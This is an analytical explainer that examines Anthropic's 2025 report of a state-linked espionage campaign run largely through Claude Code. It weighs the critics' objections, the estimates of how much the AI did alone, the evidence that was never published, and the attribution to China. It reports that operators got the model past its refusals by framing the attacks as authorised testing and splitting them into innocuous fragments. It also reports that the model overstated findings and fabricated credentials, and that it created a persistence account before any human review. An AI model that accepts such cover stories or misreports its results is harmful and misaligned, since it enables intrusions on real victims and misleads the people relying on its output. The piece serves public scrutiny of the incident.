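# Was the 2025 cyber espionage campaign reported by Anthropic run by AI?

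## What Anthropic reported

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to hack into companies and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful. The campaign was unusual for how much of the work the AI did, rather than for its scale. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, and that people stepped in only for a few decisions. This account comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page technical report, and from a shorter post Anthropic published the same day under the same title.

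Security researchers soon objected. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the attackers, and Daniel Card called the whole thing "a marketing stunt".

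Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an AI agent is a model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command, then uses the result to choose the next action, while a person checks in occasionally. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works this way. Programmers use it to have Claude write and run code and operate other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, so that Claude can, for instance, control a web browser. None of this is specific to hacking. The attackers added an attack framework, which is software they built around Claude to give it tasks, track its progress and connect it to hacking tools.

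Anthropic presented the case in a threat intelligence report. Such reports usually label the attacker, describe the victims and methods, and list indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders can use to search their own systems for the same attacker. For example, the entry on a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attribution, targets, the use of AI at each stage and the names of the malware, and has a heading for indicators. The November 2025 report has most of these parts but no indicators. The "GTG" in its label for the attackers stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's in-house designation for people it has caught abusing AI.

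### How the campaign ran

An automated system at Anthropic flagged the activity in mid-September 2025, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days they worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic published its report about two months after the detection. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), later told Congress that Anthropic detected the activity within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. His testimony is in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's official transcript of the hearing.

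In the full report, Anthropic divides the attacks into six phases. People did nearly everything in phase one. They picked the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and entered them into the framework. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators got it to cooperate by passing the attacks off as authorised security testing.

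In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude surveyed the systems of several targets at a time and catalogued possible weak points and the hundreds of services it found. The operators had set the general direction but did not guide the search.

In phase three, Claude researched those weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tested whether the code would work and wrote up the results. It then had to stop at an approval point, where a human reviewed the results and decided whether to authorise the next step, in this case breaking in. In one example Anthropic gives, which runs from the first scan to a foothold inside the network, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

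Phase four began once an operator approved it. Claude collected credentials, such as usernames and passwords, inside the network, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each one gave access to. Operators reviewed what Claude had collected and decided whether it could enter especially sensitive systems.

Anthropic reported the most autonomy in phase five, data collection. In the attack on one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted records, identified the proprietary material and sorted it by intelligence value. In a second worked example, Claude worked for two to six hours, and the human spent five to twenty minutes reading the findings and approving what to take. Claude downloaded the complete results to a "local system" before that approval. If that means the attackers' own machine, the data had already left the victim's network before the human approved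 taking it.

Phase six, documentation, went on throughout. Claude kept structured notes on what it had found, stolen and tried, so that one operator could take over from another or resume after a break. Anthropic also saw signs that the group gave other teams its access to some victims for longer-term spying.

The 80 to 90 percent figure covers what Anthropic calls tactical work across all these phases, and how to read it is disputed. In its shorter post, Anthropic adds that an attack needed a human at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". In the full report, a campaign starts when an operator enters a target, so the total across some 30 targets would be well above six, even if many attempts stalled early.

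### Why Anthropic called it a first

Anthropic wrote in the post that it believed this was "the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention". There are serious reasons to treat it as new. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, told the same House hearing that until recently government-backed hackers had used generative AI mostly for troubleshooting, research and writing. GTG-1002 had Claude run commands against live systems and act on the results. Anthropic knew of no earlier documented case in which an AI agent had gained access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection. It said the targets accessed in this campaign included major technology corporations and government agencies. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team.

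Much of the evidence that Claude was working by itself is about speed. Anthropic wrote that, at the peak, Claude made requests at a rate that human hackers could not match. The shorter post first gave this rate as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November Anthropic corrected it to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is slower by a factor of hundreds. The full report had the lower rate from the start, so this looks like a mistake in summarising rather than a change in the findings. A few requests a second is still faster than anyone types commands, which still suggests that a machine was issuing them. But an ordinary script can easily run at that pace, so speed alone cannot show that the AI was making choices. Anthropic also reported more relevant evidence, a large gap between the data going into the model and the text coming out, which fits a system analysing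 stolen files better than one explaining things to a person.

In August 2025, three months before it reported the espionage campaign, Anthropic published a *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describing a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and then demand ransoms, some above $500,000. Security researchers call this kind of attack "vibe hacking", in which the attacker has a coding agent carry out the operation on the victim's network. In November Anthropic called the new campaign a significant escalation because, in the earlier case, humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations" and already had access to the victims' networks when they started.

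In August, Anthropic had described AI's role somewhat differently, writing that AI models were performing sophisticated attacks and "not just advising on how to carry them out", and that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark that OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reproduces. The August victims included government bodies and a defence contractor. Claude had made strategic decisions, such as which data to take and how much ransom to ask, whereas in November Anthropic attributed strategy to the humans.

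So Anthropic had already reported both action on live targets and one person doing the work of a team. Its August report also had a case study of a Chinese actor that used Claude across nearly all the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework in the laboratory earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The campaign reported in November differed in that it gathered intelligence for a state rather than extorting money for a criminal, had more targets, and involved less frequent human intervention. The claim that it was a "first" rests mostly on the reduced human intervention, which is also the hardest difference to establish from outside.

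### What Anthropic conceded

Claude's results were unreliable. They included credentials that did not work and publicly available information presented as major discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since the operators had to check all of the results.

Anthropic's documents differ on how often Claude made such errors. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". In the post, which presumably reached far more people, it dropped the word "frequently" and wrote that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or passed off public information as secret. Both statements can be true, because overstating a result and inventing one are different faults, but the post gives the milder picture. The difference matters because the more often Claude was wrong, the more human checking the operation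 needed. In his written statement to Congress in December, Graham wrote that the models hallucinated "frequently".

GTG-1002 also used ordinary tools, relying overwhelmingly on open-source software that professional security testers use every day. It put its own programming effort into connecting those tools to Claude. Anthropic concluded that many others could run a campaign like this because it needs no special tools, though sceptics could take the same fact as a sign that little had happened. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, said that the methods may not have been new, but that having AI coordinate the whole attack was a critical development.

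*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), scored the risk of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, although it had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors in the medium-risk group. The paper attributes the difference to the way the group had an agent chain those techniques together. Anthropic designed the score, which counts the model's contribution to the harm, so the result restates the company's view more than it tests it. Anthropic's prediction that the method would spread has held up, at least in its own investigations. By September 2026, it was reporting that the method had reached every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

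Graham gave the most sober account on 17 December 2025, in sworn testimony to two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security. By then, some lawmakers had gone further than the company. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, said the case showed that complex attacks could now proceed "with little-to-no human intervention". Graham wrote in his statement to the committee that the attack "fundamentally" required a human operator at several decision points. He also wrote that a majority of the infiltration attempts had failed, which a handful of successes out of 30 implies but neither November document states as plainly. He added that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, and that Claude had applied methods already known to security practitioners, on a larger scale.

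## How much of the operation did the AI run?

Tentler, the Phobos Group founder, objected that security professionals use the same models and, in his experience, get flattery, refusals and nonsense. TechRadar quotes him asking why the models would give these attackers "what they want 90% of the time". But he misreads the figure, which is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, not how often it did what the attackers wanted. Most of the break-ins failed, and the operators had to check Claude's results because it kept making things up. The cover story about authorised testing is at least a plausible reason why Claude didn't refuse. Tentler's remaining doubt is whether the public models of September 2025 could carry an attack through many steps at all.

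Beaumont complained that the attacks contained nothing new, calling the techniques "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, took a similar view in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought the case looked more like "advanced automation" than autonomy, and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. One such framework is Metasploit, a free toolkit that security testers have used since 2003. It packages known exploits so that a user can launch one with a few commands. Although Metasploit automates much of an attacker's work, most people would still say that the attacker ran the break-in.

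The comparison with Metasploit fits the tools but not how they were chosen. Metasploit launches whatever exploit a person or a script selects. By Anthropic's account, Claude read the scan results, picked a weak point, wrote code to exploit it and worked out which stolen password opened which system. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, told TechRadar that defenders faced nothing new except less time to react, but also that an AI agent had taken "the place of the human that would normally drive those tools". Beaumont's point about the tools is therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that Claude was using them.

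The low success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how well the attacks worked, whoever ran them. If a "handful" means four or five, the attackers got into 13 to 17 percent of their targets, but there is no published baseline for human hackers against the same targets. Uren (2025) points out in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* that an error-prone AI still helps an attacker who isn't fussy about victims, if it allows many more attempts.

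The failed attempts may have inflated the 80 to 90 percent figure, though. An attempt that stalls early consists mostly of reconnaissance, which Claude did with little supervision and which ordinary scanners automated long ago. If most of the 30 attempts ended at that stage, they would raise the AI's share of the total without showing that it could run a whole intrusion. Anthropic gave no breakdown by target.

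### The human work

Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the campaign was "the most autonomous misuse we've seen", but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". An operator would enter a target and click a button to start the system. Klein said the hardest part was building that system, which people did by writing scripts, setting up servers and connecting Claude to the hacking tools. Uren thought this looked more like a research project on how to use AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation. Like Graham, Klein thought that one operator with the finished framework could do the work of about ten people.

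Klein also described more human review than Anthropic's worked example of a break-in shows. He said Claude listed what it had found at a target, then waited for a human to review the list before testing for weaknesses. Graham also described a review at that stage. In the worked example, Claude scans the target, writes an exploit and tries it out before any human review. The group may have supervised some targets more closely than others, or loosened its control over time, so the example may show one of the more autonomous runs rather than a typical one.

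Anthropic used the operators' working hours as evidence that they were Chinese, but the hours also suggest close supervision. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham mentioned lunch breaks. Claude could work for hours between approvals, so an operator could have started a run in the evening and read the results the next morning. If activity mostly stopped when the operators went home, the operation depended on them more than "largely autonomous" suggests. However, Claude may have kept working after they left, since the reported hours may cover only the operators' own activity.

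### Was it "AI-orchestrated"?

Anthropic called the campaign "AI-orchestrated" in the title of its report. The report describes Claude's role in two ways, and whether the word fits depends on which is right. Anthropic first wrote that the framework used Claude as "an orchestration system" that broke complex attacks into small tasks and gave them to other instances of Claude. In the next paragraph, it described Claude as "an execution engine within a larger automated system", where Claude carried out specific actions while the "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack, moved it from phase to phase and collected the results.

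If the first description is right, Claude planned the attack by working out which tasks were needed and assigning them. If the second is right, Claude carried out tasks it received one at a time from software that people had written. The tasks would still require a capable model, but in that case people orchestrated the attack in advance by writing the software.

Accounts differ on whether Claude Code orchestrated the operation. In its letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described Claude Code as "both the orchestrator and execution engine". Uren wrote that Claude Code orchestrated the entire system and aggregated the results, although Anthropic had said that the orchestration logic did the aggregating. Graham's statement to the committee fits Anthropic's description better, since in it "the framework's orchestration engine" gives Claude its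 tasks.

Anthropic's two accounts also differ on who split the attacks into small tasks. According to the full report, Claude did, but according to the shorter post, the attackers did. The difference matters because the group also used the splitting to hide its purpose. An instance of Claude that split up a whole attack must have seen the whole plan, even if it believed it was doing authorised testing. If every instance saw only a harmless-looking fragment, the plan was in the software or in the operators' heads.

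The two descriptions could both be accurate. An instance of Claude could have planned the work within a phase, such as what to scan next, while ordinary code moved the attack between phases and stopped it at the approval points. This seems the most likely arrangement, but it is a guess. Either the framework's code or the group's prompts would show whether it is right, but Anthropic has published neither.

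### The human share in numbers

Anthropic estimated Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent, but has variously described it as a share of "all tactical work", of "the campaign" and of the campaign's "tasks". These are different quantities. Tactical work excludes choosing the targets and deciding what to steal, so Claude's share of it should be higher than its share of the whole campaign. Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not explain how it calculated a percentage from them.

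The two worked examples allow a rough check, using the operator's share of the total time that the operator and Claude spent. In the break-in example, that share is between 2 minutes out of 242 (about 1%) and 10 minutes out of 70 (about 14%).

| What is counted | Human input | AI input | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, break-in example | 2–10 minutes | 1–4 hours | 1–14% |
| Time, data theft example | 5–20 minutes | 2–6 hours | 1–14% |
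| Workers, by Graham's estimate | 1 operator | work of 10 people | 9% |
| Total effort, by Anthropic's estimate | not itemised | not itemised | 10–20% |
| Key authorisation decisions | all | none | 100% |
| Work including building the framework | unknown | unknown | higher by an unknown amount |

The 1 percent figure pairs the shortest human review with the longest AI run, and the 14 percent figure pairs the longest review with the shortest run. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, the human share was 3 to 5 percent, well below Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. If Anthropic meant something like time by "effort", the operators must have spent much of their time on work that the examples leave out, perhaps sorting out Claude's false findings.

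Time is a crude measure of work. It includes periods when Claude may have only been waiting for a scanner's results. But the group ran many instances of Claude at once, so one hour of elapsed time could include many hours of Claude's work.

The ten-person estimate avoids this problem because it is based on how many people the same work would have needed. If the operator is counted in addition to the ten, the human share is one eleventh, or about 9 percent. If the operator was one of the ten, it is 10 percent. This roughly agrees with the 80 to 90 percent figure but does not confirm it independently, because Graham offered that figure as an illustration of the ten-person estimate. It also isn't clear what tools the ten people are assumed to have, and a team with good scripts and scanners needs fewer members than one working by hand. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity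 agency, raised this problem when she wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI", as opposed to what standard tools could have done.

Counting decisions instead of time suggests the opposite, since people made all the key ones, from choosing the targets to deciding what data to take in the end. But this count overstates the human role as much as measuring time overstates Claude's, because it leaves out every choice that nobody had to authorise. Some of those choices were serious. In the data theft example, Claude created an account for getting back in later before any human reviewed its work. An operator who spends a few minutes reviewing several hours of results is also relying heavily on Claude's own summary. Still, the operators could stop an attack at each approval point, and Claude could not continue without them.

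None of these percentages includes the work of building the framework, which could change the answer a lot. Klein didn't say how many hours that took, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose one operator worked for ten days while Claude did the equivalent of 100 days of human work. The human share would be 9 percent. If three developers had first spent 20 working days each on the framework, the human share would rise to 41 percent. If the group used the framework for ten such campaigns in total, the human share across all of them would be 14 percent. It would be lower still if the developers had an AI write some of the code, as they may have. So even with complete records, the AI's share would depend on whether the work on the framework is all counted toward this campaign or divided among later ones too.

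### What the speed proves

Anthropic wrote that the tempo of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The tempo rules out a person typing each prompt, but a script could produce the same tempo by sending Claude prompts in an order that someone chose beforehand. Claude would do the work at each step, but would not decide which step came next.

The rate is also less remarkable if many instances were running. Graham told Congress that the attackers used a network of many accounts, with separate instances of the model working on different parts of the attacks. Thirty instances, each making one request every ten seconds, would together make three requests a second. At that rate, 5,000 requests would take less than half an hour, so the "thousands of requests" at the peak could have come in a short burst.

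In a later case, attackers used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator, but they followed playbooks prepared in advance for the scanning and the theft. An observer could not tell from the request rate alone whether the agents had planned the attack themselves.

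Better evidence would be Claude changing course because of something it found. Anthropic describes this happening, for instance when Claude wrote code tailored to a particular weakness. Earlier testing makes that believable. The security firm Irregular tested Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic in 2025, and its report *From Scripts to Strategy* says the model adapted to the system in front of it rather than following rigid procedures. The model solved 31 of 48 hacking challenges.

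### Could the models of 2025 do this?

Other evidence from 2025 suggested that Tentler was too pessimistic, although the evidence did not match the campaign very closely. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the New York University researchers reported that their ransomware prototype worked from reconnaissance to the ransom note, even with fairly modest open models. But they left out lateral movement, the spread from one machine to others on the network, which was a central part of the GTG-1002 attacks. An AI tool from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the rankings at HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. But finding a flaw is only an early stage of an intrusion.

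Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, come closer. *Incalmo* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, tested leading models on 40 networks with several machines each. The models mostly failed to get through them on their own. The researchers then added a layer of software that let the model choose broad steps while specialised components handled the details. With this layer, which mattered more than the size of the model, the system reached critical assets in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

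Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, on nine ranges from the same project, but without the extra layer. On five of them, no model obtained any critical assets. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* called this a sign of "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Feedback from red teamers, who probe a model for dangerous abilities, also suggested that it could not carry out such attacks.

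This is awkward for Anthropic because about two weeks earlier it had detected the campaign it would later call largely autonomous. The attackers also presumably used an older model, since Anthropic caught them before it released Sonnet 4.5, which matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure in these tests. Anthropic has not said which model they used.

The attack framework probably explains much of the discrepancy. In a later comparison on one range, Anthropic found that the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave up before locating its targets, but stole all the data when it used the Incalmo software. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without that software in two of five attempts. GTG-1002 had its own purpose-built software and people to catch Claude's mistakes, so it could well have got results that Tentler and his colleagues did not. But this explanation also weakens Anthropic's headline claim,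 because it attributes less of the attackers' success to Claude.

### What later models can do

The models have improved a lot since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

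AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If ten such tasks had to go right in a row, with nobody correcting mistakes, the chance of success would be about 11 percent. AISI tightly limited computation in this test, so the estimate understates what the model can do, but a human who stepped in occasionally could still make success much more likely.

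Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That makes Mythos look less exceptional, but it also means more than one company's models had reached this level. Attackers have also been using AI more. For the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mostly describes productivity gains and early proofs of concept. By May 2026, the group was describing a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI models in attacks.

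Real networks are harder than most of these tests. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the models started with access to the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time when nobody was defending. An AI defender stopped them completely in one scenario and cut the number of compromised machines by 45 percent in another. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that the leading systems could complete part of a realistic attack but were still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers", and that their results varied a lot from run to run.

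This evidence makes it hard to argue that AI models cannot string together the steps of an attack, but it does much less to answer the other objections. Beaumont could still be right that the techniques were old and detectable, and the later tests don't show how much of the work went into the framework.

The tests also can't show what happened in September 2025. Mythos Preview did not exist then, and its success on a practice network is no evidence that an older model did something similar against real companies. Even a perfect test of the model that GTG-1002 used would show only what Claude could have done. The group might have scripted steps that Claude could have planned itself, because a script is more predictable than a model that sometimes invented its results.

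## What could outsiders check?

Only records of the campaign could show what happened in September 2025, and Anthropic published none. Its report contains no indicators of compromise, prompts, logs or code, and names no victims. It lists the types of hacking tools the group used, such as network scanners and password crackers, but The Stack, a technology news site, noted that it named no specific tools. Each kind of missing evidence would have let outsiders test a different part of Anthropic's account.

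| Missing evidence | What an outsider could have tested with it |
|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Whether the same attackers had been in the outsider's own network, and whether their servers matched those of known groups |
| Names of victims | Whether the victims' own records showed a break-in |
| Names of tools | Whether existing security products would have caught them |
| Prompts | Whether the operators gave Claude broad goals or step-by-step orders |
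| Activity logs | How often people stepped in, how often Claude was wrong, and where the 80 to 90 percent figure came from |
| Framework code | Which steps the attackers had fixed in advance |

Critics complained mostly about the missing indicators. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn objected in a post quoted in The Stack that without such traces "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable".

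In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Beaumont agreed with Jeremy Kirk, another critic of Anthropic's report, and called the report "odd". Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being "called out" over how easily existing defences would detect the group's open-source tools. This explanation is weak because Anthropic openly said that the group relied on common tools. File fingerprints of those tools would have been little use, since they would also match legitimate testers' work. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have helped more, although the group used a network that disguised where its traffic came from.

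Even a full set of indicators would not have settled the dispute about autonomy. An address in a victim's logs looks the same whether a person, a script or Claude was directing the attack. The security firm Volexity faced this problem in October 2025, when it reported that a group believed to be Chinese was using language models in its attacks. Volexity published indicators but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI. It based its conclusion on the combination of the campaign's pace, its variety and some decisions that made no sense.

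Anthropic could read what the operators asked Claude to do but, as it acknowledged, could see only their use of Claude. This made successful break-ins harder to count, because Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not had. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" a handful of intrusions, but did not explain how. Perhaps the victims confirmed them privately.

Easterly, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, asked for more direct evidence of what the AI did. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but listed what remained unknown: how the chains of agents operated, where Claude made things up, how often humans had to intervene and how reliable the results were. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, so that defenders could learn from them. The number of human interventions is probably the easiest item on her list to publish, because Anthropic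 could count them in its logs and the total would not help another attacker.

Some of the secrecy is easy to justify. Publishing working prompts would show others how to get past Claude's safeguards, and a company that lost data to spies may not want Anthropic to name it. But a redacted timeline of one attack would have carried much less risk and answered several of Easterly's questions.

### What private sharing can establish

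Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. He said the information was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI labs. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

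The evidence Anthropic shared may be enough for recipients to run their own checks. A cloud provider could search its records for the attackers' addresses and see which customers they had contacted. Another AI lab could check whether the same people had accounts there. Anthropic is also much less likely to have invented the campaign, because it shared evidence with experts who could expose a fake.

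The public, however, can't see what Anthropic sent, or whether anyone found a match or disagreed with its conclusions. A recipient that found nothing would have little reason to announce it, and might have promised to keep the material confidential. Organisations without such an agreement could not use the indicators to search their own networks.

As far as the public record shows, no victim, government or other company has confirmed the campaign from its own evidence. Within a day of the report, in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, listed what would help outsiders check it. The list included indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from affected organisations, a government's support for the attribution, and more detail on how Anthropic detected the attacks. Only a little of the last item has since appeared.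 Graham told Congress that Anthropic looks for suspicious activity with classifiers trained on cyber misuse and with YARA rules, which search data for known patterns, and that one of these systems had set off the investigation.

This silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account. Hacked organisations often say nothing if they can avoid it, and most of the attempts failed, so only a handful of organisations would have a break-in to confirm. Anthropic also says it coordinated with the authorities, and Graham repeated the account under oath. Inventing the whole campaign would have been reckless. But Anthropic is still the only source for the more detailed claims, such as Claude's share of the work.

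### The link to China

Whether the group was Chinese and whether Claude did most of the work are separate questions, because a criminal gang in another country could have run the same system.

In its full report, Anthropic called the group Chinese and state-sponsored without giving reasons, but Klein gave some to CyberScoop. He cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that fitted the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He also said the operators kept office hours, took weekends off and paused during a Chinese holiday. He said he could not reveal all the evidence.

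Graham's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security contains a similar list. He wrote that Anthropic "assessed with high confidence" that the group was affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. He first cited technical evidence from the "sophisticated obfuscation infrastructure" that the group used to reach its Claude accounts and avoid detection, then the group's targets, working hours and observance of Chinese national holidays.

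The infrastructure could be the strongest of this evidence. If the group's servers had appeared in earlier attacks traced to China, anyone with their addresses could check the match, but Anthropic hasn't published the addresses. Behaviour is less reliable evidence when an AI chooses many of the techniques, because some of the habits investigators see may be Claude's. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* raises the related problem that identifying groups by their behaviour may become much harder as attackers use AI to write their malware. Outsiders can't assess the targets without their names, and spies from many countries are interested in large technology companies and government agencies.

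The working hours are limited evidence that the group was Chinese. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and a group that wanted to look Chinese could keep Chinese hours. The pattern of free weekends may also be based on only three or four weekends, if the group used Claude only in the less than four weeks between its first confirmed attack and the last ban.

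A pause on a Chinese holiday would be better evidence, but neither Klein nor Graham said which holiday it was. The first confirmed attack came around the start of September, and the bans should have been nearly complete by the end of the month, but China's official calendar for 2025 had no public holiday between early June and 1 October. The group may have been using Claude for preparation since the spring, or Klein may have meant a lesser occasion, such as the 3 September commemoration of the end of the Second World War. Anthropic could clear this up by giving the date.

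Even proof that the operators were Chinese would not show that the state had sent them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described another espionage group, whose Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic also wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. That weakens any inference about who was behind GTG-1002 based on how professional it looked.

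China denied involvement. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu called the attribution "unfounded speculation". China's government regularly rejects accusations of hacking, so it would probably have denied this one even if it were true. But Lin was right that Anthropic had published no evidence. The attribution is plausible, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust. MITRE ATT&CK, whose entry on the campaign follows Anthropic's account, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

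### Why use a closely watched American model?

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought Claude was an odd choice for Chinese state hackers. She told CyberScoop that they have their own private models, and that a company like Anthropic has the security staff to catch them. The security researcher known as the Grugq similarly asked in The Stack why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI. Saade's explanation was that the group "did want to be seen". She suggested that the operation was a message to Washington that Beijing's hackers could do what everyone feared.

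The group's efforts to hide count against Saade's theory. It spread its work over many accounts and disguised where its traffic came from. It also apparently passed its access to other teams, which would have made little sense if it expected Anthropic to catch it and warn the victims. The cover story and the split-up tasks prove little, because the group needed them to get Claude to cooperate at all. Saade could reply that governments sometimes send messages they can deny, and that the group only wanted Anthropic to catch it eventually, but with those additions almost any behaviour would fit the theory.

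Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was good at coding and at working as an agent. He added that Chinese state hackers had to use an American model because US restrictions on chip exports had held back Chinese models. Anthropic lobbies for those restrictions, so this claim serves its interests. But Claude could have been the better tool in September 2025 even if the restrictions were not the reason.

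Other spies have also chosen to use Claude. The Star reports that in August 2025 Anthropic described Chinese hackers using it against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group doing much of its work with Claude. These groups probably didn't all want publicity. Anthropic can see only the hackers who use Claude, so Chinese hackers could be running most of their AI-assisted operations on private models without Anthropic knowing.

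### Anthropic's motives

After the report came out, US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape the rules to their own advantage. LeCun accused them of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Others thought Anthropic was just advertising. A security consultant quoted in The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

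Anthropic did stand to gain. In the report, it advised security teams to try AI for defence and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. Graham later cited the campaign in Congress as a reason to keep the chip restrictions. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had released open models that stricter rules might have hurt.

However, the disclosure also embarrassed Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety and had to admit that attackers had used a false story to get around Claude's safeguards. In Fox Business, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised the company's transparency but used the case to argue that the logic of racing to deploy such systems "appears fundamentally flawed". A company would be unlikely to invent an incident that exposes it to this criticism. It might still exaggerate a real one,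 because the ability to run a spying campaign also makes its model look impressive as a product.

Anthropic would have had the same reasons to publicise an accurate account as an exaggerated one, so its motives can't show whether the report was exaggerated. LeCun didn't identify any error in the report in his message to Murphy. Anthropic's motives matter more when deciding how far to trust claims that nobody else can check. Victims and the authorities could have contradicted Anthropic if it had lied about contacting them, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had overstated Claude's share of the work or picked its most striking examples.

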